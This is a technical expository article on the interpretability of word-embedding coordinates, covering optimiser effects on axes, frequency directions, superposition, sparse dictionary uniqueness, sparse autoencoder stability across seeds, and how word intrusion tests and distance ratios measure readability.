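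A more direct test used pairs of small transformers. In an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, just as word and context vectors affect the loss only through theirs. Singh rotated both matrices in one copy of a network, which left its outputs unchanged, and trained the two copies on the same data in the same order. With stochastic gradient descent, their outputs stayed the same up to rounding error. With Adam, their outputs differed after one step, by about ten thousand times as much as those of two copies separated only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56 per cent.

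### word2vec and GloVe use different optimisers

The word2vec program uses plain stochastic gradient descent. *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong* (2019) quotes the lines of the released C code that multiply the error by a single learning rate, `alpha`, and apply the result to every coordinate. The same lines appear in a variant of the program for sentence vectors, which jasonwbw (2014) posted as *Tomas Mikolov's "Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents" code*. In that variant, the rate starts at 0.025 for skip-gram or 0.05 for CBOW and falls steadily during training. The code takes some shortcuts, such as looking up $\sigma$ in a table of 1,000 values, but the lookup uses only the dot product, so rotation doesn't affect it.

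In this variant, only the choice of starting values depends on the axes. The context vectors start at zero, and each coordinate of a word vector starts at a random value between $-1/(2d)$ and $1/(2d)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The starting points therefore fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than along the axes. This should hardly matter in practice. Early training amplifies patterns that involve thousands of words, and each coordinate of such a pattern starts as a weighted sum of thousands of independent random numbers. Such sums are approximately normal, and a vector of independent normal values with equal variance has no preferred direction. The conclusion that the axes are arbitrary is therefore well supported for word2vec.

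GloVe's case is less clear. Pennington and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad, using an initial learning rate of 0.05 and 100 passes over the counts for 300-coordinate vectors. A re-implementation from the Apache Software Foundation follows the standard AdaGrad rule, dividing each entry's gradient by the square root of the sum of that entry's squared gradients. Su (2017), in *A More Elegant Word Vector Model (Part 4)*, reports that Stanford's code departs from this rule but doesn't explain how. The argument holds as long as different coordinates of a word have different divisors.

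Singh trained no word vectors and did not include AdaGrad among the nine optimisers, so applying the result to GloVe is an inference. The inference is direct for textbook AdaGrad, because its first step replaces every gradient entry with its sign, and the criterion excludes such rules. A version with one running sum per word, shared by all of that word's coordinates, would meet the criterion. Singh's experiments don't show how much this matters for GloVe's final vectors, which would have to be measured.

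Even if AdaGrad had a large effect on the axes, it would not make the coordinates readable. It takes smaller steps on coordinates that have had large gradients, and nothing in its update rule favours coordinates that each cover a single topic. Experiments with Adam show how an optimiser can depend on axes for reasons unrelated to meaning. When Maes and colleagues applied a random rotation to the whole parameter space of the language model GPT-2, Adam took 16 per cent longer to train it. But when they used axes computed from the gradients, Adam trained faster than in the original axes, so a model's original axes are not necessarily the best ones for its optimiser.

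A fairly easy way to test whether AdaGrad gives GloVe's axes a stable identity is to train GloVe twice from independent starting values and look for pairs of coordinates, one from each run, that rank the vocabulary in nearly the same or nearly the opposite order. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to AdaGrad, so at most it could make the same axes recur in a different order and with different signs. Rettenmeier's report that word vectors come out in a random orientation on every run counts against recurring axes, but doesn't quite rule them out, since the same axes in a different order would also look random to anyone who compared only coordinates with the same number.

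In Singh's matrix-sensing runs, the final imbalance between the two factors was also much larger under Adam (5.37) than under gradient descent (0.06). GloVe may be less prone to this imbalance than those runs were. Pennington and colleagues point out that when the table of counts is symmetric, GloVe's two sets of vectors play the same role and differ only in their random starting values. There is therefore no systematic reason for one set to grow longer than the other.

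### A shared mean and the frequency directions

Word vectors spread out more in some directions than in others, although the earlier estimate that a typical coordinate explains a three-hundredth of the variance in size assumed that they spread out equally. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that word2vec and GloVe vectors have a large common mean, up to half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, about ten directions still had much more variance than the rest, and a word's position along the top two was closely related to its frequency.

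In GloVe the loss does not determine the mean at all. Su shows this by adding the same vector $c$ to every word vector and every context vector:

$$(w_i+c)^{\top}(\tilde w_j+c)=w_i^{\top}\tilde w_j+w_i^{\top}c+\tilde w_j^{\top}c+c^{\top}c$$

Besides linear transformations, GloVe also allows a shift of its vectors. Adding the same vector $c$ to every $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ leaves the loss unchanged if the biases are adjusted to match. The shift adds $w_i^{\top}c$, $\tilde w_j^{\top}c$ and the constant $c^{\top}c$ to each dot product. The first term depends only on word $i$ and the second only on word $j$, so the biases $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ can absorb all three. The cosines between vectors do change, and they all approach 1 as $c$ gets longer.

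Skip-gram has no biases, and its mean vector comes largely from negative sampling. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-coordinate skip-gram and GloVe vectors for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia articles. They took the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and computed the dot product of each with their average. In skip-gram, all the products were large and positive. The word vectors occupy a narrow cone, and the context vectors point roughly the opposite way.

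Mimno and Thompson explain the cone by the balance of forces early in training. All dot products are then close to zero, so $\sigma$ is close to 0.5, and a real neighbour pulls on a word vector about as hard as each noise word pushes it away. With five noise words, the pushes outnumber the pulls five to one, and the word and context vectors move into opposite regions. When they raised the number of noise words from 1 to 15, the average dot product with the mean also rose, and ten random starts at each setting gave indistinguishable results. The effect also grew somewhat with the number of coordinates, up to 500.

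Levy and Goldberg's formula for the ideal dot product fits this account. If two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, their pointwise mutual information is zero and the ideal value is $-\log k$, where $k$ is the number of noise words, or about −1.6 for five. Most pairs of words are largely unrelated, and the simplest way to give them all a negative dot product is to add one shared component to every word vector and an opposing one to every context vector.

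In the GloVe vectors, by contrast, a word's position along the mean vector depended strongly on its frequency, with common words towards one end and rare words towards the other. The most frequent words also formed their own cluster. CBOW produced the public Google News vectors, so the narrow cone may not appear there in the same form.

Single coordinates show traces of the cone too. Mimno and Thompson flipped the sign of every skip-gram coordinate with a negative average, and most of the 50 coordinates then had clearly more positive than negative values. Replacing all the remaining negative values with zero barely lowered the vectors' rank correlation with human similarity ratings, which fell from 0.283 to 0.276 on SimLex and from 0.556 to 0.542 on MEN, another set of rated word pairs. Training need not have singled out those 50 axes to produce this lopsidedness, because a long mean vector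 has a sizeable component on most axes in almost any orientation.

### How this distorts lists of top words

Directions with high variance affect individual coordinates much more than ordinary directions do. Suppose a frequency direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance of 300-coordinate vectors, the rest is spread evenly, and the axes are randomly oriented. Frequency then accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance of a typical coordinate, thirty times the share of an ordinary direction such as size. On the coordinate closest to the frequency direction, with a loading of about 0.17, it accounts for half. Sorting words by that coordinate would put many common words at one end and many rare ones at the other. A reader might see a pattern in the list or dismiss it as noise, but the order would reveal little about meaning.

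Vector length also matters. Su reports that GloVe's vectors for stop words, such as *the* and *of*, are much longer than those for ordinary words. A vector twice as long has values twice as large on average. If the values are roughly normally distributed and one in 740 ordinary words exceeds a given cutoff, one in 15 words with vectors twice as long will exceed it. Words with long vectors can therefore appear at the top of many coordinates even if they are unrelated to the other words there.

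Shifting the mean adds the same amount to every word's value on a coordinate, so it leaves the order of the words unchanged. But it can reverse a ranking by absolute value, which Subramanian and colleagues used to make their lists. If mathematical words score 0.3 on a coordinate and cookery words score −0.4, the cookery words rank first by absolute value. Adding 0.5 to every score changes these to 0.8 and 0.1, and the coordinate now looks like it is about mathematics. In GloVe, both versions fit the text equally well.

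A coordinate with a large mean or a wide spread will be among the strongest for a great many words, whatever they mean, which causes trouble for a reader who looks up a word's strongest coordinates. Pennington and colleagues normalised each coordinate across the vocabulary before computing word similarities, which would have made little difference if all coordinates already had the same scale. In the *SPINE* lists, *mathematics* shares strong GloVe coordinates with *internet* and *remote*, which may also be due to such coordinates. If each word's top three were drawn at random from 300, any two words would share one only about 3 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the sample is only three words and related words should share coordinates more often than chance predicts.

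The random orientation of the axes probably explains why those lists are hard to read better than word frequency does. *Kashmir*, *tito* and *dioceses* are not especially common words, and no stop words appear among the examples.

The mean and the dominant directions are easy to remove. Mu and Viswanath subtract the average vector from every word, then delete each word's components along the few directions with the most variance. This improved off-the-shelf vectors on tests of word similarity and on sorting words into categories. Subtracting the mean alone is less clearly useful. When it was subtracted from Mimno and Thompson's skip-gram vectors, agreement with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN.

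Deleting the frequency direction should keep common words from crowding into the lists, but it won't make the typical coordinate readable. In the example above, 90 per cent of that coordinate's variance comes from the other 299 directions, which remain as mixed as before.

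## Why no rotation can give every feature its own axis

A feature here is a property that some words have and others lack, such as being edible or relating to law, and that the vectors represent by a direction. Vocabularies seem to have far more than 300 features, so some features have to share an axis whichever rotation is chosen. If there were at most 300, the arbitrary orientation of the axes might be fixable by finding a rotation that lines up each feature with its own axis.

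A space with 300 coordinates has at most 300 mutually perpendicular directions. A rotation preserves angles, so it can put two features on separate axes only if their directions were already perpendicular. With 2,000 features, at least 1,700 will have no axis of their own.

Telling words apart takes far fewer coordinates than giving each property its own axis. Nineteen yes-or-no coordinates would be enough to give each of the 400,000 words in GloVe 6B a different code. Axes run short only if one wants to read each property separately, and the size of the shortage depends on how many such properties there are.

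### Word senses and discourse atoms

One estimate comes from research on ambiguous words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, discuss *tie*, which has a single vector for the article of clothing, the drawn match and the physical act. They show that under a simplified model of how text comes about, this vector is roughly a weighted average of the vectors the senses would have if each had its own spelling:

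$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th sense, and its weight $p_i$ is the share of the word's occurrences with that sense. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced each pair with one made-up word throughout the text, and trained vectors for the made-up words. With ten pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted averages. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, the cosine was still 0.77.

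The equation doesn't reveal what the senses are, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore required all words to share one set of building blocks. They looked for $m$ vectors $A_1,\dots,A_m$ of length one such that every word vector is nearly a sum of a few of them:

$$v_w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j+\eta_w$$

The search minimizes the errors $\eta_w$ while allowing at most $k$ of the coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ to be nonzero. The paper calls the building blocks discourse atoms because each stands for something a text can be about. It uses 300-coordinate vectors trained with its own method on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but reports similar results for GloVe and word2vec. The best settings were $k=5$ and $m\approx2{,}000$.

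The words nearest to one atom include *membrane, mitochondria* and *cytosol*, and those nearest to another include *orchestra, philharmonic* and *conductor*. The five atoms for *tie* cover clothes, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom is a mistake, as a word's fourth or fifth atom often is.

A program set to find 2,000 atoms will find 2,000 in any data, so the count alone is weak evidence. Better evidence is that when Arora and colleagues repeated the search with different random starts, a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. They used this agreement to choose $m$. They discarded about 100 atoms as meaningless, but they also consider the atoms too coarse to stand for individual senses, since the lexical database WordNet distinguishes far more than 2,000 senses. The number of features depends on what one counts,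 but it is hard to find a way of counting that gives as few as 300.

### How 300 coordinates can hold more than 300 features

Arora and colleagues described the senses of a word as lying in "linear superposition". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "superposition" for any representation that holds more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space contains very many directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, a typical pair has a cosine of about ±0.06, and even the closest of the 2 million pairs usually has a cosine below about 0.3.

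Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze five features into two coordinates and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In one orientation, the pentagon has these coordinates:

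| Feature | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

B has the largest second coordinate, followed by C. If B were geography and C computing, the top words on that coordinate would mix the two, much like GloVe's list with *kashmir* and *algorithms*. Rotating the pentagon changes which features get mixed, but no two of the five directions are perpendicular, so at most one can lie along an axis.

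We can still recover the features as long as few of them occur together. We can test for A by taking the vector's dot product with A's direction, subtracting 0.31 and replacing any negative result with 0. A on its own gives 0.69, and each of the others on its own gives 0. But if B and E occur together, their sum is (0.62, 0), which is 0.62 times A. The test for A gives a false positive, and the same kind of test for B or E gives 0.

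These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) supports the basic idea, finding that large language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, with overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add a correction for real text, where features are correlated. Networks can place features that often occur together in overlapping directions, so the overlap helps to recover them. Word vectors, in which related words lie close together, probably look more like this than like a set of nearly perpendicular directions.

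GloVe and word2vec may contain superposition even though, in the toy experiments, it appeared only when the network replaced negative outputs with zero. Purely linear networks kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. The word vectors in the closed-form solution for word2vec-like training likewise come from the top eigenvectors of a table of word associations. But the toy features were independent of one another, so each eigenvector could correspond to a single feature. Features in text are correlated, so one eigenvector can mix many of them.

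In that closed-form solution, a word's vector is a linear function of its row in the association table. Suppose each row is the sum of a few patterns from a set of 2,000. The vector is then the sum of the same few patterns, each reduced to 300 coordinates. The 2,000 patterns become directions in 300 dimensions, where they cannot all be perpendicular. Linear training can therefore produce vectors with the structure that Arora and colleagues describe, even though it has no step that filters out the overlap between directions.

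Superposition and the lack of a privileged basis are different problems, and each can occur without the other. The earlier example with *king*, *queen*, *bread* and *cheese* had two features and two coordinates, so there was no superposition. A turn of 45 degrees made the coordinates hard to read, and undoing the turn made them readable again. Many image-recognition networks have a privileged basis because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but many of their neurons still respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, and if they are right, no rotation would give each feature its own neuron. Word embeddings are their standard example of a representation without a privileged basis, and they note that superposition can occur there too.

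### What people list when they describe a pear

*Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) argued for vectors with more coordinates, most of them zero, a year before word2vec came out. In the 300-coordinate vectors that the paper built by SVD, the nearest neighbours of *pear* were *mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry* and *melon*. But on the coordinate where *pear* had its largest value, the top words were *action, records, government, record* and *search*. SVD determines its axes up to sign, so an arbitrary rotation cannot explain this list.

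Murphy and colleagues start from experiments in which psychologists asked people to list the properties of everyday things. The combined answers usually came to about 10 to 20 properties per concept, and different kinds of things shared few properties. People mention legs for animals and wheels for vehicles, but they don't mention that dogs have no wheels. A dense vector, in contrast, gives *pear* a positive or negative value on each of several hundred coordinates, which also have to describe verbs, abstract nouns and function words. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a plausible model of word meaning should store only positive facts, have many kinds of features, and use only a few of them for each word.

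The argument assumes that what people list reflects what they store. But people asked to describe a pear leave out much of what they know because it is too obvious to mention, such as that a pear is smaller than a house. The listing experiments also concern concrete things, and applying them to *justice* or *although* needs further justification. The appeal to economy assumes that storing many small values burdens the mind, which the lists cannot show. And even if people do store concepts this way, a computer model could be readable without doing the same. The lists are more useful as evidence of what people find natural to name, since someone reading a coordinate has to name what it represents.

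Experiments with word vectors separately support the claim that there are too few axes. The SVD vectors performed best with 200 to 300 coordinates. The sparse vectors did much worse than SVD at small sizes and needed at least 1,000 coordinates to perform similarly, with each word using about 50 of them on average. A few hundred coordinates are evidently not enough when each word may use only a few of them.

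### How a sparsity penalty fixes the axes

Non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), the method of Murphy and colleagues, starts from a table of co-occurrence data with one row $X_i$ per word. It looks for a row of coordinates $A_i$ for each word and a dictionary $D$, whose rows are patterns shared by all words, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i\Big(\lVert X_i-A_iD\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|A_{ij}|\Big)\quad\text{with all } A_{ij}\ge 0$$

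The first term is the error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates in $A$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each row of $D$ can have length at most one, because otherwise shrinking $A$ and enlarging $D$ to match would reduce the penalty without changing the error.

The first term alone would leave the axes as arbitrary as GloVe's, because rotating $A$ and $D$ together doesn't change their product. But rotation does change the penalty. The absolute values of the vector (1, 0) add up to 1, while after a turn of 45 degrees the vector is (0.71, 0.71) and they add up to 1.41. For *king*, *queen*, *bread* and *cheese* together, the total is 4.00 on the axes for royalty and food and 5.37 on the turned axes, so minimising the penalty favours the readable axes. A penalty on squared values would not favour either set, because the total is 3.64 on both.

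Requiring non-negative coordinates can also fix the axes. This rules out the turned axes, on which *king* and *queen* have negative second coordinates. The requirement works here because *king* and *bread* are at right angles, so any turn would make a coordinate negative. If all the words lay within a 60-degree wedge, the axes could turn through 30 degrees before any coordinate became negative.

The L1 penalty has a similar limit, because it would be the same on any set of axes if word vectors were spread evenly in all directions. It singles out particular axes only if many words have values near zero along some directions. The penalty also doesn't measure meaning, though in tests people do find the resulting coordinates easier to interpret.

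There is some evidence that word vectors have this kind of structure. Arora and colleagues allowed negative coefficients, but most were positive. They suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it doesn't appear in. The result fits the idea that people store positive facts, but it comes from text alone.

A sparse dictionary can also be overcomplete, providing more axes than the original space has dimensions, which no rotation can do. With 2,000 atoms, each word gets 2,000 coordinates, at most five of them non-zero, and every atom has its own axis in the larger space.

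### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A sparse dictionary improves on GloVe's axes only if the data determine it. For a given dictionary, each vector must have only one sparse code, meaning one set of coefficients with at most $k$ non-zero values. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that guarantees this, which is that the dictionary's spark is greater than $2k$. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. If a vector had two different sparse codes, subtracting one from the other would give such a sum with at most $2k$ atoms, which the condition rules out.

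In the pentagon, any two directions are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. This means a single feature has a unique code, but a combination of two may not, which is why B and E together looked like A. For 2,000 randomly oriented atoms in 300 dimensions, the spark is 301, far more than is needed to make codes of five atoms per word unique. But real atoms are not random, and there is no known fast way to compute the spark of a large dictionary.

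The dictionary itself must also be unique. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that it is, apart from the order and scale of its atoms, if it meets the spark condition and the data contain enough different combinations of atoms. Small errors in the data then cause only small errors in the atoms. But one version of the theorem asks for

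$$m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$$

examples, which for 2,000 atoms and five per word is about $2\times10^{18}$. The Google News file has 3 million entries. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any real vocabulary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare dictionaries of different sizes in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose a dictionary describes every input exactly with at most $K$ atoms, and the inputs cover all combinations of $K$ atoms richly enough. Then any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least $2K$ atoms for some inputs. In their example, a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk coins the word *sidewalktree*. To describe a tree standing alone, that person would need two words, *sidewalktree* and a word for the absence of a sidewalk, instead of just *tree*.

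A unique best dictionary is of little use if training doesn't find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) therefore list successful optimisation as a separate condition in their theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

### What happens with different random seeds

The most detailed tests of repeatability use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a sparse dictionary for the internal vectors of a language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active at a time.

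In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets each autoencoder's starting values. For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. More training made features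 more stable at first, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features seldom recur individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every run. They are therefore not simply noise, and much of the difference between runs seems to be in the choice of axes within that subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in a single plane and recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition, and sparsity left their axes nearly as arbitrary as GloVe's.

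The method of enforcing sparsity greatly affects how stable the features are. When Gerasimov and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, 81 per cent of the features were stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable. However, the reconstruction was worse, explaining 83 per cent of the variance instead of 89. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more stable.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on two large text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in the dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. With one type of autoencoder, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those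 learned from 500 million, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. The reconstructions from the smaller runs were already close to those from the largest, so a good fit does not indicate that the same features will recur.

Readable features can also fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 network with random weights. They found few stable features, but automatically written descriptions of the features could score highly.

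There is less evidence on whether the same factors recur for word vectors. Arora and colleagues compared repeated runs, and *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports qualitatively similar factors for different embedding models, including GloVe. NNSE uses the L1 penalty that gave the most stable dictionaries on GPT-2, so its axes may recur fairly well. The two-run test suggested earlier for GloVe would show whether they do.

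## How the readability of a coordinate is measured

The standard way to test whether people can read a coordinate is to mix an unrelated word in with its top-ranked words and ask them to find it. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised this word intrusion test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of documents and give each word a probability within each theme. Word vector researchers adapted the test by treating each coordinate as a topic. The test needs human judges for every coordinate, so several groups have proposed automatic scores to replace it, but these don't all measure the same thing.

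### The word intrusion test

In the original version, a judge sees the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, in random order. Most people pick *apple* from *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. With *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* they have nothing to go on and have to guess. The intruder must have a low probability in the topic under test, so that it really doesn't belong. It must also have a high probability in some other topic, so that judges don't reject it merely because it is rare. If $S$ judges answer the question for topic $k$, judge $s$ picks word $i_s$ and the true intruder is $\omega_k$, the topic's score is the share of judges who found it:

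$$\mathrm{MP}_k=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}(i_s=\omega_k)$$

Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, answered each of Chang and colleagues' questions.

Tests of word vectors usually have five words. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) gives the common recipe: sort the vocabulary by one coordinate, take the top four words, and add a word from the bottom half of the list that is in the top 10 per cent on some other coordinate. *SEMIE* (2021), which builds vectors for small specialised collections of text, followed this recipe and produced the question

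*hyundai, crumbled, spectra, suzuki, kia*

The intruder is *crumbled*. The other four words are about cars, since the Spectra was a Kia model. If all three judges pick *crumbled*, the coordinate scores 1. A judge who has never heard of the Spectra might think of light and pick *spectra*, which would lower the score to 0.67 even though the coordinate has not changed. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because the task had required too much general knowledge in early trials.

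A judge who guesses is right 20 per cent of the time with five words and 17 per cent with six. Suppose judges always find the intruder on readable coordinates and guess evenly on the rest. If a share $r$ of the coordinates is readable, the accuracy is $a=r+(1-r)/5$, and therefore

$$r=\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

By this formula, the 26 per cent accuracy that *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) quotes for word2vec means that about 7.5 per cent of the coordinates are readable. Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. In a test of 300 questions with one answer each, guessing would usually give a score between 15.5 and 24.5 per cent.

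Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the choice of coordinates and the size of the vocabulary vary. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* tested the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each of four embeddings. In dense vectors, these coordinates may not be typical, since directions with high variance often reflect word frequency. Subramanian and colleagues tested every coordinate of their dense GloVe and word2vec vectors, and a random 300 of the 1,000 coordinates in each sparse embedding. Vocabulary size affects the scores because a larger vocabulary allows rarer words to reach the top of a coordinate's word list.

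The result also depends on whether judges see a label for the coordinate. In *Word Equations* (2020), where each coordinate has a label, judges found the intruder significantly more often when they saw the label ($p=0.040$). Perhaps it helped them recognise a theme they would otherwise have missed. But with a label such as *ant*, they could also find the intruder by comparing each word with the label, even if the top words had no obvious theme.

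Prouteau and colleagues changed both the questions and the answers that judges could give. Their judges, 19 master's students in language processing, saw three top words and an intruder, all in French. They could name an intruder, say that they were hesitating between two words, or say that all four words fitted together. Correct answers, hesitations that included the intruder and "all fit" answers add up to 62 per cent for the paper's own method, which Prouteau and colleagues compare with 26 per cent for word2vec. The comparison is unfair because two words chosen at random out of four include the intruder half the time, and a judge who says that all four words fit has not found it. Only 35 per cent of the answers named the intruder outright.

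### Themes that the test misses

A coordinate can have a clear theme and still score badly on the intrusion test. In one of Chang and colleagues' topics, the top words were *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight judges picked *taxis*, which was a real top word, so at most one found the intruder. The topic therefore scored below chance, even though its other four top words are plainly about politics.

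People who judge word vectors often seem to see some pattern in the words, even when it leads them to the wrong answer. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) had three people judge word2vec vectors with 512 coordinates. All three agreed on the true intruder in 9 per cent of the questions and on the same wrong word in 12 per cent. If they had all been guessing, the figures would have been about 1 and 3 per cent.

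Words with several meanings make the task harder. In Chang and colleagues' data, fewer judges tended to find the intruder when the displayed words had more senses in WordNet (rank correlation −0.235).

The usual test also covers only the top of the ranking. A GloVe or word2vec coordinate would fail it if legal terms gathered at the negative end but the positive end held unrelated words. Musil and Mareček therefore asked about both ends of every coordinate, 1,024 questions in all. They also ran independent component analysis (ICA), which finds new axes along which the data are as statistically independent as possible. They found that usually only one end of each new axis was readable, so they put the highest possible score at about 50 per cent. For human judges it should be nearer 60, because guessing would still solve a fifth of the questions about the unreadable ends.

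### Clues that have nothing to do with the theme

Judges can also find an intruder without seeing what the other words have in common. *Crumbled* is the only verb in its question. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* gives the example *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, in which only the intruder, *identity*, cannot be an adjective. Chang and colleagues told their judges to go by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling, but there is no way to make sure that people do.

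The rule against rare intruders works less well for word vectors than for topics. A word must be fairly common to have a high probability in a topic. But a dense vector has 299 other coordinates, and if they were independent, the chance of a word missing the top 10 per cent on all of them would be $0.9^{299}$, or practically zero. Almost any word in the vocabulary therefore passes, even a rare one. *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2016) shows a question with *poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian* and *stochastic* in which the intruder is *jodel*, the name of an aircraft maker. *Word Equations* reduces this problem by starting from the 20,000 most frequent words and dropping any that are not in lower case. An intruder with the same part of speech and about the same frequency as the top words would be safer still.

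Clues of this kind raise the score of an unreadable coordinate above 20 per cent, while stray top words lower the score of a partly readable one. The formula for $r$ leaves out both effects, so it gives only a rough estimate.

### The distance ratio

Sun and colleagues replaced the judges with a calculation. If a coordinate is readable, its top words should be close to one another and far from the intruder. Let $w_1,\dots,w_k$ be the top $k$ words on coordinate $a$, and $b$ the intruder. The average distances are

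$$D^{\text{intra}}_a=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{dist}(w_i,w_j),\qquad D^{\text{inter}}_a=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(w_i,b)$$

and the distance ratio of an embedding with $d$ coordinates is

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{D^{\text{inter}}_a}{D^{\text{intra}}_a}$$

Sun and colleagues used $k=5$ and straight-line distance, and averaged the results of ten runs, each with new intruders. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, also used $k=5$, but with cosine distance (one minus the cosine) and three intruders per coordinate.

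The formula does not specify which vectors to use for the distances. If they come from the embedding under test, even meaningless vectors score above 1. For example, suppose 50,000 words have random unit vectors in 300 dimensions. The top five words on a coordinate have values of about 0.23, and a typical intruder has about −0.05. This coordinate alone adds $0.23^2\approx0.05$ to the cosine between two top words and −0.01 to the cosine between a top word and the intruder. The other 299 coordinates add nothing on average. The cosine distances are therefore about 0.95 and 1.01, and their ratio is 1.07. GloVe's scores in the two papers, 1.07 and 1.10, are close to this random score.

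Sparse vectors can score much higher even when their coordinates have no meaning. Suppose each word has two non-zero coordinates, both 0.71, chosen at random from a thousand. Two words that share a coordinate then usually have a cosine of 0.5, and the intruder, which has a zero there, usually has a cosine of 0 with both. The distances, taken as one minus the cosine, are 0.5 and 1, so the ratio is 2, although the groups of words are random. Measuring all distances in a single reference embedding would avoid this, but it would favour methods that start from that embedding.

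Park and colleagues also used the ratio to compare the two ends of each coordinate in rotated vectors. In most cases, when one end scored high, the other tended to score low. They therefore proposed a selective version of the ratio that uses only the end where the top words have larger absolute values, which raised the score of one set of rotated skip-gram vectors from 1.60 to 2.44. For most of the rotations that keep the axes at right angles, large values and high ratios had a rank correlation of about 0.84. They take this as a sign that large values make a coordinate more readable, but at least part of the correlation is arithmetic. If the top words in the random example had values of 0.5 instead of 0.23, the ratio would rise from 1.07 to 1.36 with no change in meaning.

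### Lists of categories

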